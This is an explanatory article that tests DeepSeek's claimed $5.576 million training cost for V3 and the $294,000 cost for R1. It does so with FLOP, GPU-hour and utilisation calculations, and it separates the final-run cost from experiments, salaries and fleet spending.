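# Verifying AI developers' claims of training-efficiency breakthroughs

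## What did DeepSeek claim, and what kind of claim was it?

A training-efficiency claim is a statement by an AI developer that it produced a model of a certain quality with less computing or money than such a model usually takes. Outsiders can rarely inspect the developer's machines or accounts to check it. The best-known case concerns the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published on 26 December 2024, put the cost of training the company's new language model, V3, at $5.576 million. A month later, newspapers were comparing that figure, usually rounded to $6 million, with the billions that American companies spend on AI, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

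### How developers train a model and count the computing

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, according to Fortune (2026). The predictions depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Most of this adjustment happens in pre-training, when the model goes through a huge body of text predicting each next token. After every batch of predictions, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens a little more likely. V3 went through 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, or about 11 trillion words.

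Two shorter stages followed. In context extension, DeepSeek's engineers trained V3 to work with longer inputs, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. In post-training, they turned V3 from a text predictor into an assistant. They first trained it to imitate example answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

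All of this is arithmetic. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP. The work runs on GPUs, chips that carry out a great many such operations at once, and developers book it in GPU-hours: one chip working, or reserved, for one hour. FLOP and GPU-hours do not convert at a fixed rate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves is its utilisation (specialists write MFU, for model FLOP utilisation). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tie the quantities together in one formula:

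cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The terms before the price give the number of GPU-hours. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 25% performs 9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP needs a million GPU-hours and costs $2 million at $2 an hour. A developer can reduce that cost by designing a model that needs fewer FLOP or by raising utilisation. A lower rental price would also reduce it, but without any improvement in engineering.

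V3's design reduces the number of FLOP needed for training. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its layers contain many separate sub-networks, the experts, and a small routing calculation picks a few of them for each token. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the router in each such layer chooses 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert handles every token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token. The amount of arithmetic depends on these active parameters, so a model's total size is a poor guide to what it cost to train.

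To compare methods rather than single runs, researchers use the compute multiplier, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, gives an example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If training a model to score 40% on a coding task costs $10 million, a method with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same score for $5 million. He writes that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes one of around 2, and once in a while one of around 10. A multiplier measures the gain over a baseline, an older model or method, so a weaker baseline gives a larger multiplier.

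### The table and its caveat

DeepSeek's authors set out the cost of V3 in their introduction, stage by stage:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links between chips, made for China to comply with American export rules. Pre-training takes up nearly 96% of the GPU hours and post-training less than 0.2%, so the claim is in effect about pre-training.

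"DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" calculates the dollar figure by multiplying the measured GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It does not say that DeepSeek paid this rate, or that the company paid any rent for what the report calls "our cluster" of 2,048 H800s. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume for such chips, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

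Directly after the total, "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" says that the costs include only the official training of V3 and leave out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is an experiment that removes or swaps one component of a model to measure its effect. The table therefore gives the cost of the final training run, which produced the released model, and excludes the experiments and failed attempts that came before it.

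DeepSeek stated this limit plainly but also made the number easy to misread. The abstract gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model's "full training" without a caveat, and the introduction puts "only" before both the hours and the dollars. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, objected soon after the release in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He argued that GPU-hours are a very useful measure of how well a team uses its chips and how much its model learns per unit of compute, but that pricing a model by what its final run would cost at market rental rates is "deceptive". He later added a note that his complaint was mostly with the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had said the costs were not the full picture.

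Despite its faults, the table gives outsiders more information than they usually get. The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a successor with 1.6 trillion parameters pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, includes neither GPU-hours nor a dollar cost.

### From a table to a market fall

DeepSeek put V3's weights, the file of finished parameters, online without documentation a day before the report. When the report came out, specialists immediately noticed the line on cost. The software developer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called it by far the most interesting detail and noted that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, to train its model Llama 3.1 405B. He concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. His conclusion stays close to the report because it is about training and makes no claim about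 development. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted, was impressed, provided the model held up in further tests.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In the release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, and listed what customers would pay for R1, but gave no training cost. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, mainly with reinforcement learning, so the $5.576 million covers only part of R1's training cost. DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the added training only in September 2025, alongside a paper in *Nature*. That cost was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

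Over the weekend after R1's release, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported that this was the largest one-day loss of value by any company in the United States until then, and that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Analysts at the brokerage Cantor described a fear that spending on GPUs had peaked, but they did not share it and expected the industry to want more computing. The cost table had by then been public for a month, and the R1 release had added nothing to it, so investors were not reacting to new information about cost.

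News reports changed what the number referred to. NBC DFW reported that V3 took "less than $6 million to build", then immediately cited the billions that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spend on processors. Greg McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, applied the figure to R1 and put it at 3% to 5% of o1's reported cost, though he also quoted an investor, Gavin Baker, who pointed to the caveat and called the $6 million figure wildly misleading. Sherin Shibu, in *DeepSeek AI Cost Less Than $6 Million to Develop*, treated it as a development cost and compared it with spending by Meta and Microsoft.

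The confusion continued into April 2026, when Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have trained V3 on "just $5.6 million worth of processors". That describes the value of the chips, which is a different quantity again. Lambert gives the market price of one H100 as $30,000, so 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million.

### Four claims in one number

People who argued about the $6 million were arguing about at least four different statements:

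1. The final training run of V3 used 2.788 million GPU-hours.
2. DeepSeek developed V3 for about $5.6 million.
3. V3 was far cheaper than models of equal quality.
4. Methods of training have leapt forward.

DeepSeek explicitly made the claim about GPU-hours. It invited the comparison with other models by stressing its "economical" costs alongside benchmark scores, and it expressly declined to make the claim about development. Each claim could be true while the next is false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

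The GPU-hours figure can be checked by calculation and against records. Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size. The size, the number of training tokens and the speed of the chips give a rough estimate of how long the run should have taken. Epoch AI did this calculation and found the stated figure believable. The weakest input is the number of tokens, which outsiders cannot verify, as Amodei pointed out. Logs from the cluster would confirm or refute the GPU-hours figure.

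Much of the early scepticism did not address this claim. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that as he understood it DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which American export rules barred from China, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Even if Wang was right, a company with 50,000 chips can train one model on 2,048 of them, and owning the rest does not change the hours that model takes. His allegation is relevant to export controls and to how much DeepSeek could spend on experiments.

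What V3 cost to develop is an accounting question. The evidence would be payroll, chip purchases, data costs and a tally of R&D compute, meaning all the computing a developer uses to build models, including experiments, data generation and failed runs. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the notion that DeepSeek spent under $6 million to develop its system "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". He was right, though DeepSeek had already ruled out that notion in its own report. According to Baker, a $6 million run can produce a model of R1's quality *if* the laboratory has already spent hundreds of millions on research and has much larger clusters to draw on. Outside estimates of the total cost are far above the price of the run. The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, for example, put DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion.

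Showing that V3 was much cheaper than its equals requires two costs measured the same way and some agreement on which models count as equal. The published ratios had neither. Scott Nover, writing for GZERO Media, cited a comparison in which Meta had spent ten times as much on its model. Willison's ratio was 11, in GPU-hours. McKenna's percentages imply something between 20 and 33, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), an academic overview, repeated a figure of 50. The ratios varied mainly because the baseline changed, while DeepSeek's figure stayed nearly the same. Setting $6 million against "billions" is worse than any of these, since it compares the cost of one training run with everything a company spends on chips, including chips used to serve its customers. Amodei's response at least compared one training run with another. He said Claude 3.5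 Sonnet, an Anthropic model he considered better than V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train, though he gave no exact number and has an obvious interest in the matter.

The claim about methods needs the strongest evidence. V3 could have cost exactly what DeepSeek stated without being a breakthrough in training methods, if the cost of reaching a given quality was already falling that fast. Amodei made this argument. He took the $6 million figure at face value, guessed that better methods and hardware were cutting costs about fourfold a year, and concluded that V3 was at best on that trend. The policy researchers Heim and Huang likewise judged the reported costs "not unprecedented" given the historical gains in algorithmic efficiency. Better data, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can also lower the cost. Distinguishing these explanations requires ablations that isolate each of DeepSeek's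 techniques at equal compute, against a baseline tuned with equal care. Other teams would then need to try the techniques and get the same savings.

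## Is the stated training run physically plausible?

Outsiders can test DeepSeek's stated GPU-hours without seeing its cluster. They estimate how much arithmetic the run needed and divide it by the GPU-hours to get the speed at which each chip must have run. A speed above the H800's peak would prove the claim false, and a speed far above what other developers reach would make it doubtful. The test below covers pre-training, which accounts for 2.664 million of the 2.788 million stated GPU-hours.

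### From tokens to speed per chip

Training has a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, in which the training program traces the error back through the layers to work out how to change each parameter. For every active parameter, this takes three multiplications per token: one in the forward pass, one to carry the error back to the layer before, and one to calculate the change to the parameter itself. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is six FLOP per active parameter per token. V3's pre-training therefore needed

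6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing that total by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or an average of 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip.

Epoch AI puts the H800's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. DeepSeek's chips would have run at about 35% of that peak. At the full 16-bit peak, which no real cluster sustains, the run would have taken 0.92 million GPU-hours. The stated figure is nearly three times that, so it is within the hardware's physical limits.

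Whether DeepSeek's number is likely depends on the utilisation that developers reach in practice. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training in its general method for estimating training costs. For V3, that range corresponds to 6.2 million to 2.6 million GPU-hours, so DeepSeek's number is at the efficient end. An outsider who knew only the active parameters and the token count would have estimated 3.7 million GPU-hours by assuming 25% utilisation, about 40% more than DeepSeek's number. DeepSeek's claim requires a well-tuned cluster, but not unprecedented efficiency.

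### Why Epoch AI's first estimate was 23%

In January 2025, Epoch AI did the same calculation and got a utilisation of 23%. It used the same amount of arithmetic and the same number of hours, but a different peak throughput.

DeepSeek ran most of V3's multiplications on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but which the chip can in theory process twice as fast. Epoch AI therefore calculated utilisation against the chip's 8-bit peak, which it took to be 1,500 trillion FLOP per second because it assumed DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800, a plug-in card. A few months later, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek employees, reported that the company uses the SXM version, a faster module that sits directly on the server board. Doubling that version's 16-bit peak gives an 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion FLOP per second, which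 lowers utilisation to 17%.

No single peak is quite right, because DeepSeek kept some sensitive operations, including attention, in higher precision. The choice of peak doesn't change the GPU-hours, but it affects how good the engineering looks. Epoch AI calculated 23% utilization against the 8-bit peak and concluded that the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. Against the 16-bit peak, the same run looks well tuned. Both readings are fair, because DeepSeek used its chips well by the usual standard but fell far short of the theoretical speed of 8-bit arithmetic.

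### A second set of figures from DeepSeek

Zhao and colleagues also published measurements of V3's training speed on 2,048 chips. They tested two network layouts to see whether the cheaper one slowed training. The speeds were almost identical, at 272.80 billion and 272.52 billion tokens a day.

These measurements let us check the reported GPU-hours without counting FLOP. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.25 days. On 2,048 chips, that is 2.67 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1% of the figure in the cost table.

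The detailed figures that DeepSeek published months apart, for different purposes, are also consistent with each other. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each training step used 15,360 sequences for most of the run, with a maximum length of 4K (4,096) tokens, which makes 62.9 million tokens a step. Zhao and colleagues measured 19.926 seconds per step, which gives 4,336 steps and 272.8 billion tokens a day. Their breakdown of a step into computing, waiting and updating adds up to 19.90 seconds, including 2.06 seconds in which chips were idle because one group was waiting for another.

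Zhao and colleagues give a utilisation of 38.94%, somewhat higher than the 35% above, although both calculations use the 16-bit peak. The gap arises because the rule of six FLOP per parameter omits part of attention, the component that compares each token with the tokens before it. These comparisons multiply data from one token with data from another and involve no parameters. They bring Zhao and colleagues' count to about 250 billion FLOP per token, while the rule gives 222 billion. Zhao and colleagues also give a utilisation of 43.73%, which includes comparisons with later tokens, whose results the model never uses.

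One run can therefore have at least five utilisation figures:

| What the calculation counts | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Peak (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only, 16-bit peak | 343 | 989 | 35% |
| Parameters only, 8-bit peak assumed by Epoch AI | 343 | 1,500 | 23% |
| Parameters only, 8-bit peak of the SXM version | 343 | about 1,980 | 17% |
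| Parameters and the attention that the model uses, from Zhao and colleagues | 385 | 989 | 39% |
| Parameters and all possible attention, from Zhao and colleagues | 432 | 989 | 44% |

A utilisation figure means little unless the developer also states the peak throughput used to calculate it and how they counted operations. Tokens per chip per day is harder to misread.

### Could the network keep up?

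Arithmetic and network speed both limit how fast a cluster can run. V3's experts are spread over many chips, and each token must travel to the eight experts the router picks for it in each of 58 layers. If the network is too slow, the chips sit idle.

Epoch AI estimated that sending each token's data (7,168 numbers of two bytes each) to eight experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^20 bytes of traffic. At 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, that would take a little over 11 days. This covers only the outward trip in the forward pass. The results also have to come back, and the backward pass needs both trips again, so communication in a simple design could easily take more than the entire 55 days.

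The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the same problem and says communication between servers would take about as long as the computation itself. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers and sent data to the experts in 8-bit form. Each measure halves the traffic in Epoch AI's worst case, so together they cut the 11 days to about three. The engineers then scheduled most of the remaining transfers to run while the chips were computing. This required 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication, leaving 15% fewer for arithmetic.

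The stated speed is believable only if these measures worked about as well as DeepSeek reports. Zhao and colleagues measured more than 40 gigabytes per second per chip in the kind of traffic that mixture-of-experts models produce, close to what the links can carry. DeepSeek also released its communication code, so others with similar hardware can time it themselves.

### An estimate from textbook formulas

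In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out general formulas that use a language model's dimensions to estimate the compute needed to train it. He then checked them against V3's reported GPU-hours, without using DeepSeek's training speed. From the number of layers (61) and the width of the model (7,168), the formulas give 38 billion parameters in use per token, close to DeepSeek's 37 billion. For the whole training run they give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which Press converts to about 2.5 million GPU-hours. He called the agreement with DeepSeek's 2.8 million "remarkably good".

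The match between Press's estimate and DeepSeek's figure is partly luck, because two errors in the estimate push it in opposite directions. Press counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while the other estimates count two, which lowers his total. He also assumes that DeepSeek did most of the training on sequences of 32,000 tokens, which raises it, because pre-training used sequences of about 4,000 tokens and these need much less computation for attention. With both errors corrected, his formula gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is almost exactly 250 billion FLOP per token multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, so the corrected formula supports DeepSeek's account of the arithmetic. The GPU-hours fit less well. At the 300 trillion FLOP per second that Press assumes for each chip, the corrected total would take 3.4 million GPU-hours, which is more than DeepSeek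 reports because DeepSeek's reported speed is higher.

His dollar figure is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because he prices a chip at $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour, while DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour. The number of GPU-hours is therefore easier to estimate than their price.

### What the released weights reveal

Of the quantities in these calculations, outsiders can confirm the model's size with the most confidence. The configuration file that DeepSeek released with the weights lists the dimensions of every layer, and Epoch AI used it to count the parameters in V3's experts:

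58 layers × 256 experts × 3 tables of parameters × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion

Attention and the remaining parts bring the total to 671 billion parameters. The same file also gives the active parameters. The nine experts that handle each token, out of 256, have 23 billion parameters, and the parts that every token passes through make up the rest of the 37 billion. DeepSeek could hardly misstate these numbers, because the model would not run with other dimensions.

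The weights do not show how many tokens the model was trained on. Training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so training on 30 trillion tokens would produce a file of the same size. At the same speed, that run would have taken 5.4 million GPU-hours and cost about $10.8 million at $2 an hour. That is why Amodei added a caveat about the token count. Epoch AI found 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable and in line with other models of this scale, which makes the number believable but does not confirm it.

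Press's estimate does not help here, since he also relies on the reported token count. The measurements by Zhao and colleagues do not help either, because they give the training speed in tokens per day but not the number of days. Those measurements also come from DeepSeek, as does every other figure for the speed of its cluster. The close agreement between the two documents makes a careless error unlikely, but false figures could also agree if the company had kept them consistent.

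A smaller doubt concerns what the 2.664 million GPU-hours measure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000. DeepSeek seems to have calculated the total from a rounded speed rather than read it from a log. If so, the figure may leave out time lost to broken chips and restarts, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a common and often costly problem in long runs. DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model because training had gone wrong, but a failed chip can stop a run without harming the model. The error is probably small next to the factor of two that a false token count could produce.

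Another reason some people doubted the stated amount of compute was that V3 scored better than models trained with more, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI answered that V3 has a better design. That explanation is reasonable, but the calculation above cannot confirm it, because it shows only that a model of V3's size can process 14.8 trillion tokens in the stated time, not how good the resulting model should be.

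### Testing the method on R1

R1 is a rare case where such outside estimates can be checked. Epoch AI estimated the cost of turning V3 into R1 in January 2025, and DeepSeek published its own figure eight months later.

The main part of the work was reinforcement learning. At each step, the model wrote several answers to each of a set of questions, and a program scored them, for example by comparing the final result with the correct one. DeepSeek first applied this directly to V3's base model, which produced an experimental model called R1-Zero, and later used a similar procedure for R1. Epoch AI estimated the arithmetic for R1-Zero by multiplying six numbers:

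steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8 FLOP

The last number is 8 instead of 6 because V3's attention needs a lot of arithmetic when the model generates text. Epoch AI used graphs in DeepSeek's paper to estimate about 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per answer. The paper did not give the number of questions and answers, so Epoch AI took 1,024 questions with 64 answers each from DeepSeek's earlier work, and called this its biggest source of uncertainty. The result was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $1 million at the same utilisation as in pre-training. R1 needed further training after R1-Zero, but Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for everything after V3 because it thought it might have set the number of questions too high.

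DeepSeek disclosed the cost in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), its peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. The training used 512 H800 chips, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. Creating the example answers that R1 learned to imitate took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The sum is easy to rebuild:

| Stage | Calculation | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
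|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | stated directly | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The authors describe the training of R1 as taking "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four days are 96 hours. The longer time would add about $16,000 to the cost at $2 per GPU-hour, which is an assumed rental price, as it was for V3.

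Epoch AI's estimate for everything after V3 was thus about 3.4 times too high. That is quite close for a guess based on so little information, but the inputs were much further off than the result. An updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's original paper on the model, gives the missing settings for R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question.

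| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

R1-Zero generated about a hundredth as many answers during training as Epoch AI had assumed. If the cost had fallen in proportion, the run would have cost around $10,000. It cost $202,000 because the chips worked much more slowly than in pre-training. With 5.3 million answers of 4,000 tokens each, Epoch AI's formula gives 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Over 101,000 GPU-hours, that is 17 trillion FLOP per second per chip, less than 2% of the 16-bit peak. Even if the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, utilisation would be only around 5%, a level Epoch AI had considered and rejected as unrealistically low. Epoch AI therefore overestimated the amount of computation about a hundredfold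 and the chips' speed about twentyfold, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

The low speed can be explained. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic unless the chip is working on many answers at once. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each round generated 8,192 answers, or 16 per chip, which were then used for 16 training steps. The run had 650 rounds, and none could end until its longest answer was finished. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 after that. If at least one answer in every round reached the limit, the chips had to wait for about 26 million tokens written one after another. At 50 tokens per second, which Epoch AI gives as the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, that would take six of the roughly eight days. The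 true wait was probably shorter, since DeepSeek used a technique that often produces more than one token at a time.

The method is therefore much more reliable for pre-training than for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had published V3's token count, and utilisation in pre-training varies within a fairly narrow range, so the stated GPU-hours could not have been much lower without becoming implausible. For R1-Zero, the same calculation gives less than 2,000 GPU-hours at full 16-bit peak, about one fiftieth of what DeepSeek reports. A claim of 30,000 or 300,000 GPU-hours would also have passed the test, so outsiders depend almost entirely on DeepSeek's word for the number of chips and hours.

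### What the $294,000 headlines left out

Many reports in September 2025 presented the new figure as the cost of the whole model. The headlines *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* (CTV News) and *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* (Gizmodo) did not mention that the figure covered only the last stage. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with Amodei's forecast that a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion to build. Scientific American was more careful, as was The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, which noted in its text that the figure excluded V3.

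Adding the new figure to the $5.576 million for V3 brings the total to about $5.87 million, 95% of it for V3. Even by DeepSeek's own figures, the headlines therefore understated the cost of training R1 by a factor of 20.

The base model is also why the last stage could be so cheap. In DeepSeek's procedure, the training program scores 16 answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the average. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question, so this kind of reinforcement learning works only on a model that already gets some answers right. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% at the start to 77.9% by the end. The starting accuracy came from V3's pre-training. Amodei had guessed in January that producing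 R1 was probably very cheap "given V3", which leaves out the cost of producing V3 itself.

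## Which costs does the $5.6 million figure leave out?

DeepSeek's GPU-hours for V3 are plausible, but they cover only the last step in developing the model. They leave out the experiments, data work and any abandoned attempts that came before the final training run, as well as staff pay and chip maintenance throughout. DeepSeek has never published any of these costs. Outside estimates vary from about $11 million to more than $2 billion, mostly because they include different costs.

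### The missing items

Experiments probably account for most of the missing computing. Testing every idea on a full-size model would take too much computing, so researchers train many small ones. They use scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones, to decide which ideas to keep. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, says developers usually do thousands of runs on models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens per run. He estimated that the pre-training experiments for V3 took 2 to 4 times the compute in DeepSeek's table. That would be 5.6 million to 11.2 million GPU-hours, or $11 million to $22 million at $2 an hour.

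Such an estimate depends heavily on the mix of runs. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1.3% of V3's pre-training compute, so a thousand such runs would need about 13 times that compute. A thousand runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens would need less than 4% of V3's pre-training compute. Lambert's multiple lies well inside that range. He has trained language models, but he had no count of DeepSeek's runs, so his multiple is an informed guess.

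Post-training also requires experiments. Lambert's team at Ai2 trained about 1,000 versions of its assistant model Tülu 3 before settling on a recipe, and a table like DeepSeek's would include only the last. The 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek lists for V3's post-training are therefore more likely than any other entry to understate the work involved. Repeating that stage 1,000 times at full size would have cost $10 million, nearly twice the $5.6 million reported for the whole model. DeepSeek may have made far fewer attempts, or used smaller models, but it has not said how many it made.

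Failed runs are harder to estimate. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll V3 back to an earlier checkpoint during training, so the final run probably wasted little. The table still omits any earlier runs the company abandoned and any models it trained but never released. A failure at full scale is expensive because it ties up the main cluster. Each week lost on 2,048 chips uses 344,000 GPU-hours, or about $690,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

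Neither Lambert nor SemiAnalysis gives a figure for data work. DeepSeek's staff had to collect, filter and clean 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes people and ordinary processors as well as GPUs. According to Lambert, an early DeepSeek reasoning model called R1-Lite also generated synthetic training data for V3, so part of R1-Lite's cost arguably belongs to V3.

The table omits salaries. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought the payroll could easily exceed $10 million a year. A $10 million payroll would average only $72,000 per author, which seems low. SemiAnalysis counted about 150 employees and wrote that DeepSeek allegedly offers promising candidates more than $1.3 million, a salary at which ten people would cost more than $13 million.

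Better evidence on salaries comes from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. A breakdown by Epoch AI puts staff costs at $72 million for Z.ai in the first half of 2025 and $48 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of that year. These figures cover each company's entire workforce, include pay in shares and come from a later year, but they still make a DeepSeek payroll in the tens of millions of dollars more likely than one of $10 million.

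The figure also leaves out the cost of idle chips. The 2.788 million GPU-hours in the table amount to 57 days of work for 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek presumably kept those chips for the other 308 days of the year. At $2 an hour, a full year of the cluster costs about $36 million whether or not anyone uses it. Experiments also use chips less continuously than a final run, which engineers plan to keep the hardware busy. Denain and Wu mention time lost to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging.

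Lastly, the figure leaves out the costs of owning chips rather than renting them. The hourly rental price covers electricity, buildings, repairs and the supplier's profit, while an owner buys the chip up front and pays the other costs as they arise. Lambert estimates that electricity alone costs more than $10 million a year for a cluster of over 10,000 chips. He did not know whether DeepSeek owned its chips, but SemiAnalysis reports that the company mostly runs its own data centres. MiniMax, by contrast, has no training cluster of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, and by 2025 Z.ai's five largest suppliers were all cloud companies.

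An owner's hourly cost can be above or below the $2 that DeepSeek assumed, depending mainly on how busy the chips are. At Lambert's price of $30,000 for an H100, and before electricity and housing, a chip that lasts four years costs 86 cents an hour. If it is idle half the time, each hour of use costs $1.71.

### Rent, a year's budget and the price of a fleet

The two best-known estimates of DeepSeek's wider spending are far larger than any of these items. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis put the company's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million for operating them. Lambert thought that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost something closer to $500 million than to the roughly $5.5 million that people were quoting for V3. Both look like refutations of DeepSeek's table, but they measure different things:

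| Figure | What it pays for | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million (DeepSeek) | Rent for the final run | 2,048 | 57 days |
| About $500 million (Lambert) | All of DeepSeek's operations | The whole fleet | One year |
| About $1.6 billion (SemiAnalysis) | Buying the servers | About 50,000 | The servers' working life |
| $944 million (SemiAnalysis) | Operating the servers | About 50,000 | Not specified |

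Servers provide several years of computing, so charging their full purchase price to V3 would treat every other model trained on them as free. A yearly budget would also include spending on other models, because DeepSeek released V3's predecessor, V2, in May 2024 and was developing its reasoning models that same year.

The figures can be compared as costs per GPU-hour. If the servers last four years and the $944 million covers all four, the fleet costs about $2.5 billion and supplies 1.75 billion GPU-hours, or $1.45 an hour with every chip always busy. At that rate, V3's final run cost $4.0 million. If the $944 million covers only one year, the rate is $3.07 an hour and the run cost $8.6 million. The four-year reading seems more likely, since electricity for a fleet of this size would cost something like $50 million a year, based on Lambert's figure.

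DeepSeek's $5.576 million lies between the two results, so even if SemiAnalysis is exactly right about the fleet, its numbers do not contradict DeepSeek's figure for the run. SemiAnalysis's total is hundreds of times larger because it covers about 630 times as many GPU-hours.

### How well supported are the estimates?

SemiAnalysis says it believes the fleet has 50,000 chips, all from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the versions that Nvidia made for China. About 10,000 are H800s, the type that trained V3, and about 10,000 are H100s. The article also mentions orders for many more H20s, a later export version, so most of the remaining 30,000 would have to be H20s. These have plenty of fast memory but do arithmetic slowly, so they suit serving customers better than training. SemiAnalysis explicitly distinguishes this fleet from the 50,000 H100s that Alexandr Wang and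 others had alleged.

SemiAnalysis refers readers to its own model of chip supply for details, so they cannot check the count against public records. Elsewhere in the same article it is more cautious, and is "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. $500 million is less than a third of the $1.6 billion. Both statements can be true, but the lower figure is much easier to defend.

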